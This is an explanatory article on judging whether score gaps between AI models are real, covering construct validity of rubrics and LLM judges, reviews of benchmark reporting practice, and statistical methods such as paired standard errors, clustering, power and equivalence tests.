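# Are the differences real? Comparing AI models when the scoring criteria have not been validated

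## What does it mean for scoring criteria to be validated?

Scoring criteria are the rules that turn a model's output into a score, such as a rubric (a written description of what earns how many points), an answer key, a suite of software tests or a pass mark. They are validated when there is empirical evidence that their scores track the ability or outcome they are meant to measure. Developers, researchers and buyers of AI systems compare language models by setting them the same tasks and scoring the answers. A benchmark is a standing set of such tasks with a method of scoring. Evaluators usually report a gap, the difference between two models' scores, and interpret it as a difference in some ability such as reasoning or coding. That interpretation depends on the scoring criteria. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what counts as evidence of validity, and AI evaluators have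 taken much of their vocabulary for the problem from them.

In an invented example, models A and B answer the same 100 open-ended tasks. An evaluator writes a 0-to-5 rubric and describes the scores as a measure of reasoning. A single LLM judge, a language model used as a grader, scores all 200 answers. A averages 3.9 and B averages 3.6, so the evaluator reports that A is the more capable model.

The averages show only that one judge, using one rubric, gave A's answers 30 more points in total than B's. A may well be more capable, but concluding that from the 30 points requires several further assumptions, any of which could be false without changing the scores.

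### From an ability to a claim about it

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, divides a benchmark study into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. In the invented case, the chain runs from the ability to the tasks, then through the three parts of the metric (the rubric, the judge and the average score) to the claim.

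Psychologists call the ability or property that a tester wants to measure the construct. "Reasoning" is a loosely defined construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes two people, one who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault on others and one who also includes repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not. Similarly, if an evaluator uses "reasoning" to mean formal deduction and a reader uses it to mean planning a project, no amount of data on models A and B will resolve their disagreement until they agree on what the word covers.

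The 100 tasks are a sample of everything the word could cover, and the sample can be too narrow or too mixed. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) calls it construct underrepresentation when a test leaves out important parts of the ability, and construct-irrelevant variance when something other than the ability affects the scores. Bean and colleagues give the example of a no-calculator mathematics exam that uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Irrelevant influences can lower or raise scores. In Messick's examples, poor readers fail a knowledge test because it demands too much reading, while some pupils have an advantage on a reading test because they already know the passage well. A model whose training data included one of the 100 tasks is in a similar position to those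 pupils.

Validating a rubric also means checking how it adds up points. Suppose it gives two points for a correct conclusion, two for clear steps and one for presentation. A tidy, well-explained answer with a wrong conclusion earns 3, and a bare correct answer earns 2. That may be right if the evaluator cares more about the argument than the result. Messick argues that knowledge of how the ability works should decide such weightings, and that an ordinary total score lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another, whether or not it does so in practice.

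The judge can go wrong even with a sensible rubric. Psychologists have known since 1920 about the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every separate mark. In some of the early evidence, ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, far higher than there was reason to expect. An LLM judge could similarly let an answer's fluency affect its mark for logic.

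Averaging also hides how the models' differences are spread across tasks. If A leads B by a total of 30 points over 100 tasks, A could have scored one point higher on 30 tasks, or it could have scored 5 to B's 0 on six tasks and tied on the other 94. The gap between the averages would be the same, but only the second pattern suggests that B has a specific problem.

Finally, a claim can go further than the scores support. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics word problems, generally valid as a measure of performance on such questions. They are more cautious about treating the same scores as evidence of "logical reasoning". This is why Messick insisted that validity belongs to the meaning of a score and never to the test itself. Calling a benchmark "validated" is therefore incomplete without saying what it has been validated to measure and for what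 use.

### Reliable and wrong

Reliability is how consistent scores are across repeated measurements with different items, runs or raters (the people or models that assign the scores). Construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. A measurement can be perfectly reliable and still have no construct validity.

Suppose that the LLM judge effectively awards a hundredth of a point per word, whatever the rubric instructs, and that no answer exceeds 500 words. A's answers average 390 words and B's average 360, so A scores 3.9 and B scores 3.6. A second run produces identical scores, and the gap reappears on 100 new tasks as long as A still writes longer answers. The evaluator could truthfully report a perfect correlation between repeat runs, even though the scores measure only length. Adding more tasks would only make that measurement of length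 more precise. A mistake in an answer key has a similar effect, because every run marks the right answer wrong, which reduces validity without reducing reliability.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) places reliability and validity on a single scale of agreement between measurements. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement when the methods are as different as possible. Rerunning the same judge on the same answers tests reliability. Comparing its scores with those of a second language model using the same rubric is slightly closer to a test of validity. Comparing them with the judgments of engineers who have tried to use the answers in their work, and have never seen the rubric, is much closer. High agreement between two LLM judges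 therefore can't settle whether either of them is right.

Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency, where scores on a test's items rise and fall together, may lower validity. It counts in a test's favour only if the theory of the trait implies that the items should go together. When five criteria in a rubric always receive the same mark, they may all measure one ability, or the judge may be basing all five marks on a single overall impression.

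### The kinds of evidence

Content validity is how well a test's tasks sample the range of tasks the evaluator cares about. Criterion validity is how closely scores follow a criterion outside the test, such as whether a client accepts the work. Cronbach and Meehl call it predictive validity when the outcome comes some time after the test and concurrent validity when both come at about the same time. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, convergent validity is agreement with independent measures of the same construct, and discriminant validity is the lack of strong agreement with measures of other constructs.

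People tend to forget discriminant validity, and an example from Campbell and Fiske shows why it matters. In data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, schoolchildren rated their peers on several traits, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while the ratings of honesty and the association test's scores for honesty correlated at only 0.12. The association test's low reliability for honesty (0.38, against 0.80 for the ratings) explains only part of this gap, because random error alone would still allow a correlation of about 0.55 (the square root of 0.38 × 0.80). The method of measurement affected the scores far more than the trait did. An evaluator who has one LLM judge mark "reasoning", "accuracy" and "helpfulness" has no second method to compare against. High correlations among the three marks could mean that models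 strong in one ability tend to be strong in the others, or merely that the same judge produced all three marks.

Cronbach and Meehl developed the idea of construct validity for constructs that no single outcome fully defines, such as reasoning. They illustrated it with an invented test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, further findings are needed, because it might measure academic ambition instead. A correlation of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness would support the anxiety interpretation, and negligible correlations with social class and career aims would count against ambition.

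Validity comes in degrees, and one can sometimes put limits on it. Cronbach and Meehl consider a supposed test of creativity, with creativity defined to exclude knowledge. If the test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, at least 16 per cent of the reliable variation in its scores (0.40 squared) does not reflect creativity. If it also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that requires some creativity, at least 36 per cent does reflect creativity. This lower bound is tentative, because the test and the problem might share some irrelevant ingredient. The true share then lies between 36 and 84 per cent. An evaluator could do the same with rubric scores and answer length, provided that length is irrelevant to the construct.

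Messick later combined all these kinds of evidence under a single concept of validity. He held that no one kind is required, but that neither an expert's opinion that the tasks look relevant nor a single correlation with some outcome is enough to support an interpretation of the scores.

### What it takes to validate a rubric, a key or a pass mark

To validate the 0-to-5 rubric, the evaluator needs something to compare its scores with. The evaluator could take a large batch of answers from both models and ask people who know the field whether they would accept each answer as finished work, without showing them the rubric, the scores or the models' names. If they accept the 5s far more often than the 2s, the rubric has some criterion validity for that use. The relation should hold for A's answers and B's answers separately. A rubric can track quality well across the whole batch and still produce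 errors that are more frequent, or run in a different direction, for one model than for the other. This differential scoring error biases the measured gap between the models.

The evaluator could also run an experiment, breaking the logic of some answers without changing their length or polish, and padding others with empty sentences. Scores should fall for the broken answers and stay the same for the padded ones. Cronbach and Meehl thought a retest after a deliberate intervention was more powerful than a plain retest. They also repeated the point that a test has validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, but has little if coaching improves only the score. Similarly, when a developer has tuned a model on answers in the style the rubric favours, the evaluator needs to know whether the tuning improved the model's answers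 or only its scores.

An answer key leaves less to judgement, but it also needs checking. Competent people should be able to reach the listed answers without having seen them, and where they cannot, someone has to find out whether the key or the people are wrong. Often a program or a second language model also extracts the final answer from the model's text, and Bean and colleagues recommend testing that step for accuracy, consistency and bias. They did a similar check in their own review, where they used the language model GPT-4o mini to screen papers for relevance and compared its decisions with human labels on 50 articles. Its F1 score, which combines wrongly included and wrongly omitted papers in one figure, was 84 per cent. Fifty articles is a small sample, but it gives readers some idea of how often the screening went wrong. Even a flawless key shows only whether answers are correct,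 not how the model reached them. Models score significantly lower on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, and Bean and colleagues take this as a likely sign that the original questions were in the training data.

*An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004), a guide for educational testers, explains that panels who set pass marks translate a policy decision into a point on a scale, rather than finding a boundary that already exists. The guide borrows a distinction from the measurement theorist Michael Kane: the performance standard is the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose, and the passing score is the number that represents it. People have to choose the purpose, but data can show whether the number fits it. Under the 1999 edition of the American professional standards for testing, which the guide quotes, testers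 should, when feasible, base such cut-offs on sound data about how test performance relates to relevant criteria. They should also estimate what share of test-takers would land in the same category on a second attempt. If an evaluator declares that a score of 4 means "fit for use", somebody has to find out whether the 4s work in use and the 3s do not.

Having experts write a rubric does not replace any of this. Experts can say what the rubric should cover, which is evidence about its content, but they cannot tell from reading it how a model will earn the points. Cronbach and Meehl cite a Navy aptitude test as an example. A researcher studied how people performed on the test and found that it involved two different abilities, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl also wrote that "rationalization is not construct validation," criticizing testers who offered a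 plausible story in place of data.

An expert's verdict isn't a sound criterion just because an expert gave it, either. In another of their examples, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as "rigid", and the deciding evidence turns out to be that the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A test that counts dots in a copied drawing might be just as good a sample of rigidity. The lack of a sound criterion is a general problem in AI. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that few benchmarks, if any, have been through construct validation, so the maker of a new one can only compare it with others that may also be invalid.

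Validation can start without a validated criterion. The first thermometers could not be checked against a validated thermometer, but the mercury column mostly agreed with people's rough sense of hot and cold. Observers also agreed with one another more when they used the column, and repeated measurements of a material's melting point were nearly constant. A theory of heat later explained why, and the human sense of temperature, which had been the original criterion, became less important. Cronbach and Meehl described this as a legitimate way of lifting ourselves by our bootstraps. A rubric that rests on its author's confidence has neither the agreement with a rough criterion nor the growing body of regular results that supported the thermometer.

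### Four rival explanations

Messick treats validation as an argument that must support the preferred interpretation of a score and weaken the plausible alternatives. When model A scores 3.9 and model B scores 3.6, the preferred interpretation is that A reasons better than B, but there are four main alternatives.

1. The gap could be due to chance. Another 100 tasks, or another run on the same ones, might have put the models level or B in front.
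2. It could come from the rater. This judge may lean towards A's manner of writing, and a different judge might not.
3. The scoring rule or the test set-up could have produced it. Other weights in the rubric, a pass mark in place of an average, or different instructions and tools for the models might shrink the gap or reverse it.
4. The test could be measuring something else, such as recall or obedience to formatting instructions, in which case A's lead is real but is not a lead in reasoning.

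Ruling out one of these explanations does not rule out the others. The word-counting judge's scores would pass any test for chance, and two such judges would agree perfectly. Several explanations can also apply at once, and they can hide a difference as easily as create one. For example, a judge that favors B's style may have shrunk A's true lead from half a point to 0.3. Missing validation therefore leaves the gap unexplained, but does not show that A and B are equal. A gap that survives all four challenges is evidence of a real difference in the named ability, and that evidence is stronger the harder the evaluator tried to make the gap disappear.

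## How often are AI evaluations published without validated criteria?

There seems to be no direct count of how many published AI evaluations use validated criteria. Making one would require weighing the evidence for each paper's criteria separately. Three reviews have counted things that are easier to check: whether authors discuss validity at all, whether they report how far their raters agree, and whether they say how many times they ran the evaluation. The results are poor, but each review covers a different kind of paper, and some of the figures depend on coding that the reviewers could not reproduce well.

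### Validity and statistics in benchmark papers

The review by Bean and colleagues has the largest sample. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published no later than 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, automated screening left 522, and 29 expert reviewers, each reading papers in their own area, kept 445. A reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about the benchmark in each paper.

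By this count, 53.4 per cent of the papers gave evidence of construct validity. The codebook asked whether the authors "present their own assessment of the validity of their benchmark", and a paper could qualify by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better. The figure therefore includes weak attempts at validation and does not show that half of all benchmarks are validated.

A stricter question in the same codebook was whether authors compared their results with those from a more realistic setting, for instance by checking scores on a medical exam against how well a model supports doctors in practice. According to the underlying counts, only 23 papers, about 5 per cent, did so. The published figure is 31.2 per cent because it also includes 119 benchmarks that the reviewers already considered realistic, and a benchmark built from real tasks has less need of such a comparison.

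The reviewers also found that 78.2 per cent of papers defined what they were measuring, and that 47.8 per cent of those definitions covered contested phenomena, such as harmlessness. A contested definition leaves room for the same disagreement as "reasoning" does in the invented example, though it isn't a mistake. The papers did well at matching their claims to the scope of their own definitions, which the reviewers judged consistent in 435 cases and inconsistent in 18.

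Only 16.0 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, readers have little more than two averages, like the 3.9 and 3.6 in the invented example, to judge whether one model beat another.

Newer reviews of safety benchmarks make similar criticisms. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and argues that developers should use measurement theory to connect what a benchmark scores to real-world outcomes. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, concludes that the field still has no shared measurement language and that more benchmarks do not automatically produce more reliable evidence.

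### Rater agreement and repeat runs

LLM judges were still fairly rare in the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed. About 17 per cent of the benchmarks used one, and 81 per cent relied at least partly on exact matching against a listed answer. Two later reviews examine in more detail how researchers check their raters and their runs.

In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) coded 55 papers on agentic evaluation, where a model carries out a task over many steps, often using software tools. Caban reports that 26 of them give no statistic, such as kappa or alpha, that measures how much raters agree beyond chance.

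The count of 26 papers could be 31, because five others give only a raw percentage of agreement, which makes no allowance for chance either. But five of the 26 rated nothing (they include a survey and a guide to choosing agreement statistics), which leaves 21 of the 50 papers that had something to report. Several of those 21 describe benchmarks that use a fixed program as the grader. SWE-bench, for example, runs software tests on a model's code. There is no second rater to compare with the program, and Caban accepts that agreement is undefined there. Such a benchmark instead needs evidence that its program passes the right answers.

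Caban finds more broadly that 44 of the 55 papers, or 80 per cent, misuse, omit or under-report agreement statistics. Of these, 26 gave no statistic, five gave a raw percentage, and 11 used a statistic that did not suit their design. One of the 11 had raters use a five-point scale, then applied a form of kappa that gives the same weight to a disagreement between 4 and 5 as to one between 1 and 5. The remaining two papers chose a suitable statistic but did not justify how they interpreted its value. Excluding the five papers that rated nothing lowers the share to 78 per cent, the figure Caban would rather defend.

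Neither percentage estimates how common the problem is across the field, because Caban used a purposive sample, choosing papers to fill nine categories. He defined three of the categories partly by the result he expected. One held benchmarks with automated grading, and all nine failed. Another held benchmarks that report agreement formally, and nine of its 11 passed. Without those three categories, 28 of the remaining 30 papers failed, so his table doesn't clearly support his belief that this design inflated the failure rate.

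In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) audited papers that use an LLM judge to compare AI systems, as is done with models A and B. Five search queries, fixed before any reading began, returned 628 papers from 2024 to 2026. The headline gives this number, but Anand sampled only 320 of the papers, could code 312, and found that 227 reported this kind of comparison.

Of those 227, only 19.8 per cent state whether the evaluation was run more than once. Even that figure may be too high, because it includes papers that called the judge again only to swap the order of the answers. Fewer than half (45.8 per cent) report any kind of uncertainty. Nearly all (91.2 per cent) name the judge, but only 38.8 per cent identify the exact version, so a reader repeating the scoring often could not be sure of using the same judge. The evaluator in the invented example, who ran one judge once and published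 two averages, would be quite typical of this sample.

### Multiplying the failures together

Caban also proposes a way to combine the weaknesses of an evaluation into one number. He gives an agentic evaluation three scores between 0 and 1. V1 is how closely its tasks match the ideal mix of tasks, V2 is how closely results with simulated users match results with real ones, and V3 is how well the grader agrees with an independent reference. The validity of the whole evaluation is then at most their product:

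V_total ≤ V1 × V2 × V3

If an evaluation loses 30 per cent at the first stage, 20 per cent at the second and 25 per cent at the third, the bound is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42. Caban calls the bound heuristic and says he has not proved it.

Multiplying the three scores doesn't make sense because they don't measure what share of a common quantity survives each stage. V1 is one minus a distance between two probability distributions. V2 is an intraclass correlation, which depends partly on how much the tested agents differ, so the same simulator making errors of the same size would get a lower V2 if the agents were closer in ability. V3 is a kappa or an alpha, and a kappa of 0.75 does not mean that three quarters of anything survived a stage.

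The formula also assumes that failures at the three stages are unrelated and that every mismatch reduces validity. Suppose 40 per cent of the tasks should have been hotel bookings, but the task generator produced only flight bookings, so V1 is 0.6. If every agent handles hotels exactly as well as flights, the scores support the same conclusions as before, but the formula still caps their validity at 0.6. The cap also applies to the validity of a single score, not to the gap between two models. An error that lowers both A's and B's scores by half a point makes both scores wrong but doesn't change the gap.

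Caban does not calculate the product for any published benchmark. Three of the four he considers use a fixed program as the grader, so V3 is undefined, and for the fourth, nobody has published the necessary comparison with human graders. The more modest point behind the formula, that good agreement between judges cannot make up for badly chosen tasks, is sound.

### How well the reviewers agreed

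A review is also a measurement, since it uses a codebook to classify papers much as an evaluation uses a rubric to score models. All three reviews checked how reproducible their coding was. Bean and colleagues had two people independently code 46 randomly chosen papers. Caban coded all 55 papers himself and had three LLMs do the same. Anand used one LLM as the main coder and a second as a check, then had a person code 30 papers without seeing the models' answers. The reviews use different agreement statistics, so small differences between the values below mean little.

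| Finding | Reported share | Agreement between coders |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues: authors assess validity | 53.4% | 0.305 |
| Bean and colleagues: paper defines what it measures | 78.2% | 0.073 |
| Bean and colleagues: definition is contested | 47.8% of definitions | 0.317 |
| Bean and colleagues: uncertainty estimates or tests | 16.0% | none published |
| Caban: which agreement statistic, if any | 26 of 55 have none | 0.834 |
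| Caban: whether its use was appropriate | about 80% fail | 0.536 |
| Anand: says whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% | 0.47 between models, 0.89 with the person |
| Anand: reports uncertainty | 45.8% | 0.65 with the person |

Bean and colleagues report a mean kappa of 0.524, which they describe as moderate, across all 30 questions in their codebook. Agreement on some questions was very weak. Two reviewers gave the same answer on whether a paper defined its phenomenon only 54 per cent of the time. They would have agreed about 66 per cent of the time if each had said yes to a random 78.2 per cent of papers. This makes the 78.2 per cent figure hard to rely on, along with the 47.8 per cent, which is a share of the same definitions and depends on another question with weak agreement. The 53.4 per cent figure is somewhat more reliable, but it could still be much too high or too low.

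The 16.0 per cent from Bean and colleagues is probably more reliable, even without an agreement figure, because a paper's statistical methods are printed in the paper. Classifying those methods can still be uncertain, and Anand gives a range of 46 to 67 per cent for papers that report uncertainty. If the 16.0 per cent were too low by the same 21 points, the true figure would still be below 40 per cent. The gap between 16.0 per cent and Anand's 45.8 per cent doesn't show that practice has improved, because Bean and colleagues sampled papers that introduce benchmarks, while Anand sampled papers that compare systems.

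Caban's coders agreed well on which statistic a paper reported but much less on whether it was the right one. Agreement on the second question was 0.536, below the 0.67 that Caban proposes as a minimum for exploratory work. The share of papers judged to fail ranged from 60.7 to 84.4 per cent, depending on the coder. Between 8 and 10 per cent of the quotations the LLM coders gave as evidence did not appear in the papers. Caban therefore bases his argument on the 26 papers and treats the 80 per cent as an expert's estimate, which seems right.

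Anand's two models disagreed about how many papers say whether they repeated the evaluation. The main coder put it at 15 per cent and the other model at 29. In a sample of 30 papers, the person's answers matched the main coder's almost perfectly, so Anand concluded that the other model was wrong. But the person found only five such papers in that sample, and the main coder found six. If the rejected model was right, "fewer than one in four" is false, but "fewer than one in three" is still true. The text also gives 227 papers as the base for the rates, while the table caption gives 92.

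Only the simpler findings therefore hold up. Most of the benchmark papers report no statistical comparison, close to half of the papers Caban reviewed give no agreement statistic, and most of those Anand reviewed do not report whether anyone repeated the evaluation. The share of papers with real evidence of validity remains unknown, as does the share that misuse agreement statistics.

### Unreported and invalid are different findings

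None of these omissions shows that a benchmark is wrong. Authors may have run a check and not reported it, or the criteria may work well although nobody has tested them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, takes the 16.0 per cent to mean that many comparisons lack the analysis that a strong claim needs, not that all the differences are noise.

Anand tested whether papers that disclose more about their evaluations make sounder claims, comparing 60 published improvements with an estimate of the smallest difference that a judged benchmark can detect. Among papers that stated both the judge and the number of test items, 14 of 35 claims (40 per cent) exceeded that threshold, compared with 6 of 25 (24 per cent) among the rest. Chance could easily produce this difference. Anand also had to apply a threshold measured on one benchmark to claims made on others.

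*Auditing the Audit* (2026) covers ten model-benchmark pairs. Three were ineligible for the audit, three had a scorer that nobody had validated, two failed the audit's checks, and two passed but counted only as exploratory. According to the paper, none of these outcomes supports a conclusion about whether the benchmark is valid.

Showing that criteria are invalid requires a test that they fail. Caban cites two examples. Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. In 2026, Gurram compared human judgments with those of a grader that only searches an answer for a particular string of text. The grader agreed with each of two people at a kappa of about 0.05, close to chance, while the two people agreed with each other at 0.835. These results are evidence against those airline tasks and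 that grader, but they do not show that every benchmark published without a validation study has invalid criteria.

Reporting agreement statistics correctly can also reveal bad criteria. In one of the 11 papers that Caban credits with doing so, three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of LLM responses about mental health. Their alpha was −0.203, which means they agreed less than chance would predict.

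## Could the gap be due to chance?

Models A and B answered 100 of the many tasks the evaluator could have set, and another 100 might have produced a different gap. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to measure this uncertainty for language models, using methods long used in other experimental sciences. Miller treats a test's items (its tasks or questions) as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible items. The evaluator wants to know the average score over the whole population but sees only the average over the draw.

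Evaluators rarely choose their items at random. Only 17.1 per cent of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used random sampling, whether alone or with other methods. Miller's calculations therefore account for the chance involved in drawing these 100 tasks rather than others like them, but they can't correct a collection that over-represents one kind of task.

### Standard errors and paired comparison

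Suppose each model's 100 scores have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread around the average) of 1.1 points. The standard error is the typical distance between the average of a sample this size and the average over the whole population. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of scores, so here it is 1.1 / √100 = 0.11 for each model. Because both averages are uncertain, the gap between them has a standard error of √(0.11² + 0.11²), or about 0.156.

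A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. If the evaluator repeated the exercise many times with fresh tasks, about 95 per cent of the resulting intervals would contain the true gap. For the gap of 0.3, the interval is about −0.005 to 0.61. This just includes zero, so the evaluator cannot rule out at the usual 5 per cent level that A and B are equal.

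This calculation does not account for the fact that both models answered the same tasks. A hard task tends to lower both scores, and subtracting B's score from A's on each task removes that shared effect. If the 100 differences have a standard deviation of 1.2, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between the two models' scores, the standard error is 0.12 and the interval is about 0.06 to 0.54. The interval excludes zero, so the gap is now statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, although the answers and scores have not changed. Miller calls this a "free" gain in precision and recommends paired analysis wherever practical.

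Pairing also distinguishes the two patterns described earlier that could produce A's 30-point lead. If A won 30 tasks by one point each, the differences would have a standard deviation of only 0.46, and the interval would be 0.21 to 0.39. If A won six tasks 5–0, the interval would be 0.07 to 0.53.

A reader who has only the published averages can't do a paired analysis, but can roughly estimate the paired standard error if the test has right-or-wrong answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models question by question. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a gap was close to the standard error of one model's own accuracy, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For models that get about 70 per cent right on 500 questions, this is about 2 percentage points, so a gap must be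 about 4 points to be significant.

### Items that come in groups

These formulas assume that the items are independent. But many tests include several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how strongly scores within a group are correlated. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering increased the standard error by only about 10 per cent.

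*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much less precise scores become when test problems are grouped. It used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that produces many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of a small mathematics model's score was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each draw contained ten versions each of ten templates. In the second case, the ordinary 95 per cent confidence intervals were about as wide as in the first, but only 51 per cent of them contained the true score.

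Survey statisticians estimate this loss of precision with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. Qiu's estimate of ρ was 0.74, so ten groups of ten have a design effect of about 7.7, and the 100 problems give about as much precision as 13 independent ones. Tasks from the same software project in SWE-bench were much less correlated (ρ was about 0.04).

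In the invented example, suppose the 100 tasks are five questions on each of 20 documents, and the differences between A and B correlate at 0.3 within a document. The design effect is then 2.2, which raises the standard error from 0.12 to 0.18. The interval becomes −0.05 to 0.65, which includes zero, so the gap is no longer significant.

Adjusting for groups works badly when there are few groups. Qiu tried a common way to adjust, resampling whole templates. With ten templates, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true score 85 per cent of the time. When all the tasks came from one software project, none of the intervals contained the true score, because a single project gives no information about how projects differ. Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from earlier results on the same benchmark.

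### Repeated runs

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At any temperature above zero, a second run on the same 100 tasks can produce different answers and different scores. Miller divides the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a score into two parts. One is the variation in expected scores from one item to another, which Wang calls data noise. The other is the variation among a model's answers to the same item, which Wang calls prediction noise.

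Averaging several answers per item reduces only the prediction noise. In Miller's illustration, the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. Collecting two answers per item instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. The evaluator has to average the answers to each item before computing the standard error, rather than count ten answers to one item as ten items.

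Averaging helps more when the comparison is also paired, because pairing removes much of the data noise. Wang gives figures for models that solve about half of HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Without pairing or averaging, a gap must reach 11 percentage points to be significant. Either method alone lowers this to 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4.

If prediction noise makes up half the variance of the paired differences between A and B, five answers per task from each model would reduce the standard error from 0.12 to about 0.09. For the same gap of 0.3, the interval would then be 0.12 to 0.48.

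Some evaluators rerun a benchmark several times and report only the spread between runs, which leaves out the data noise. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, with no randomness, and get 50 and 52 right. Every rerun would produce the same two scores. The first model's score would typically vary by about five from one set of 100 questions to another, so a lead of two is weak evidence that the second model is better. The spread between runs is enough only when the evaluator cares about those exact questions, as with a driving test whose questions are all public.

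Setting the temperature to zero also makes reruns agree, but Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under test and can turn prediction noise into data noise. In one of his examples, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model gets each question always right or always wrong. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging over reruns cannot reduce it.

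An evaluator can check the whole procedure by comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If the method often produces significant gaps in this null test, its standard errors are too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60 per cent too small. If the standard error of 0.12 in the invented example were 40 per cent too small, the correct figure would be 0.20 and the interval would include zero.

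### Small tests

The multiplier of 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, which implies that averages of many independent scores follow an approximately normal, bell-shaped distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well this approximation works with few questions. They simulated right-or-wrong tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5 per cent of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

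The failure is easiest to see with extreme scores. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the model could never make a mistake. For the same score, the Wilson interval, an alternative from 1927 that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single model, runs from 84 to 100 per cent.

To compare two models on the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian method, which starts from an assumption about which accuracies are plausible and updates it with the results. Their main simulations drew the true accuracies from the same even spread that the method assumes, which favored that method. They also tried other distributions and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the usual ones. They disagree with Miller only about small tests, and accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

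The 92.5 per cent figure does not apply directly to a 0-to-5 rubric, but small numbers can matter there too. In the pattern where A wins six tasks and ties 94, the whole gap depends on six results. A sign test, which does not use the normal approximation, gives the probability that all six untied tasks would favour the same model if each model were equally likely to win. That probability is about 3 per cent, so the gap is still significant, though less clearly than the interval suggests.

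### When no difference appears

Statistical power is the probability that an evaluation will find a significant gap when a true difference of a given size exists. For 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Miller's formula for the number of items, in its simplest form, is

n = (2.8 × SD / δ)²

where SD is the standard deviation of the paired differences and δ is the difference to be detected. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, an evaluator needs 969 questions to detect a difference of three percentage points.

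With 100 tasks and a standard error of 0.12, the minimum detectable difference between A and B is about 0.34. If their true difference is exactly 0.3, about three in ten repetitions of the evaluation would fail to find it. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 1,130 tasks. (Wang's figures for HumanEval are lower thresholds. They show how large an observed gap must be to count as significant, and a true difference of exactly that size would reach significance only half the time.)

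A non-significant gap is weak evidence that two models are equal. The unpaired interval of 0.00 to 0.61 is compatible with no difference, but also with a difference of 0.6.

To show that two models are close enough, the evaluator has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter. This is the equivalence margin. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests, checks that the true gap is neither above the margin nor below its negative. In practice, the whole 90 per cent confidence interval must lie inside the margin. (It is 90 rather than 95 because each of the two tests allows a 5 per cent error on one side.)

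Suppose the equivalence margin is 0.25 points either way. The 90 per cent paired interval for A and B is 0.10 to 0.50, which extends beyond the margin, so the evaluator can't call them equivalent. If a third model, C, averages 3.64 and its differences from B have the same spread, the interval for C and B is −0.16 to 0.24, and the evaluator can call them equivalent. With only 25 tasks, that interval would have been −0.35 to 0.43, and the evaluator couldn't have concluded either that the models differ or that they are equivalent.

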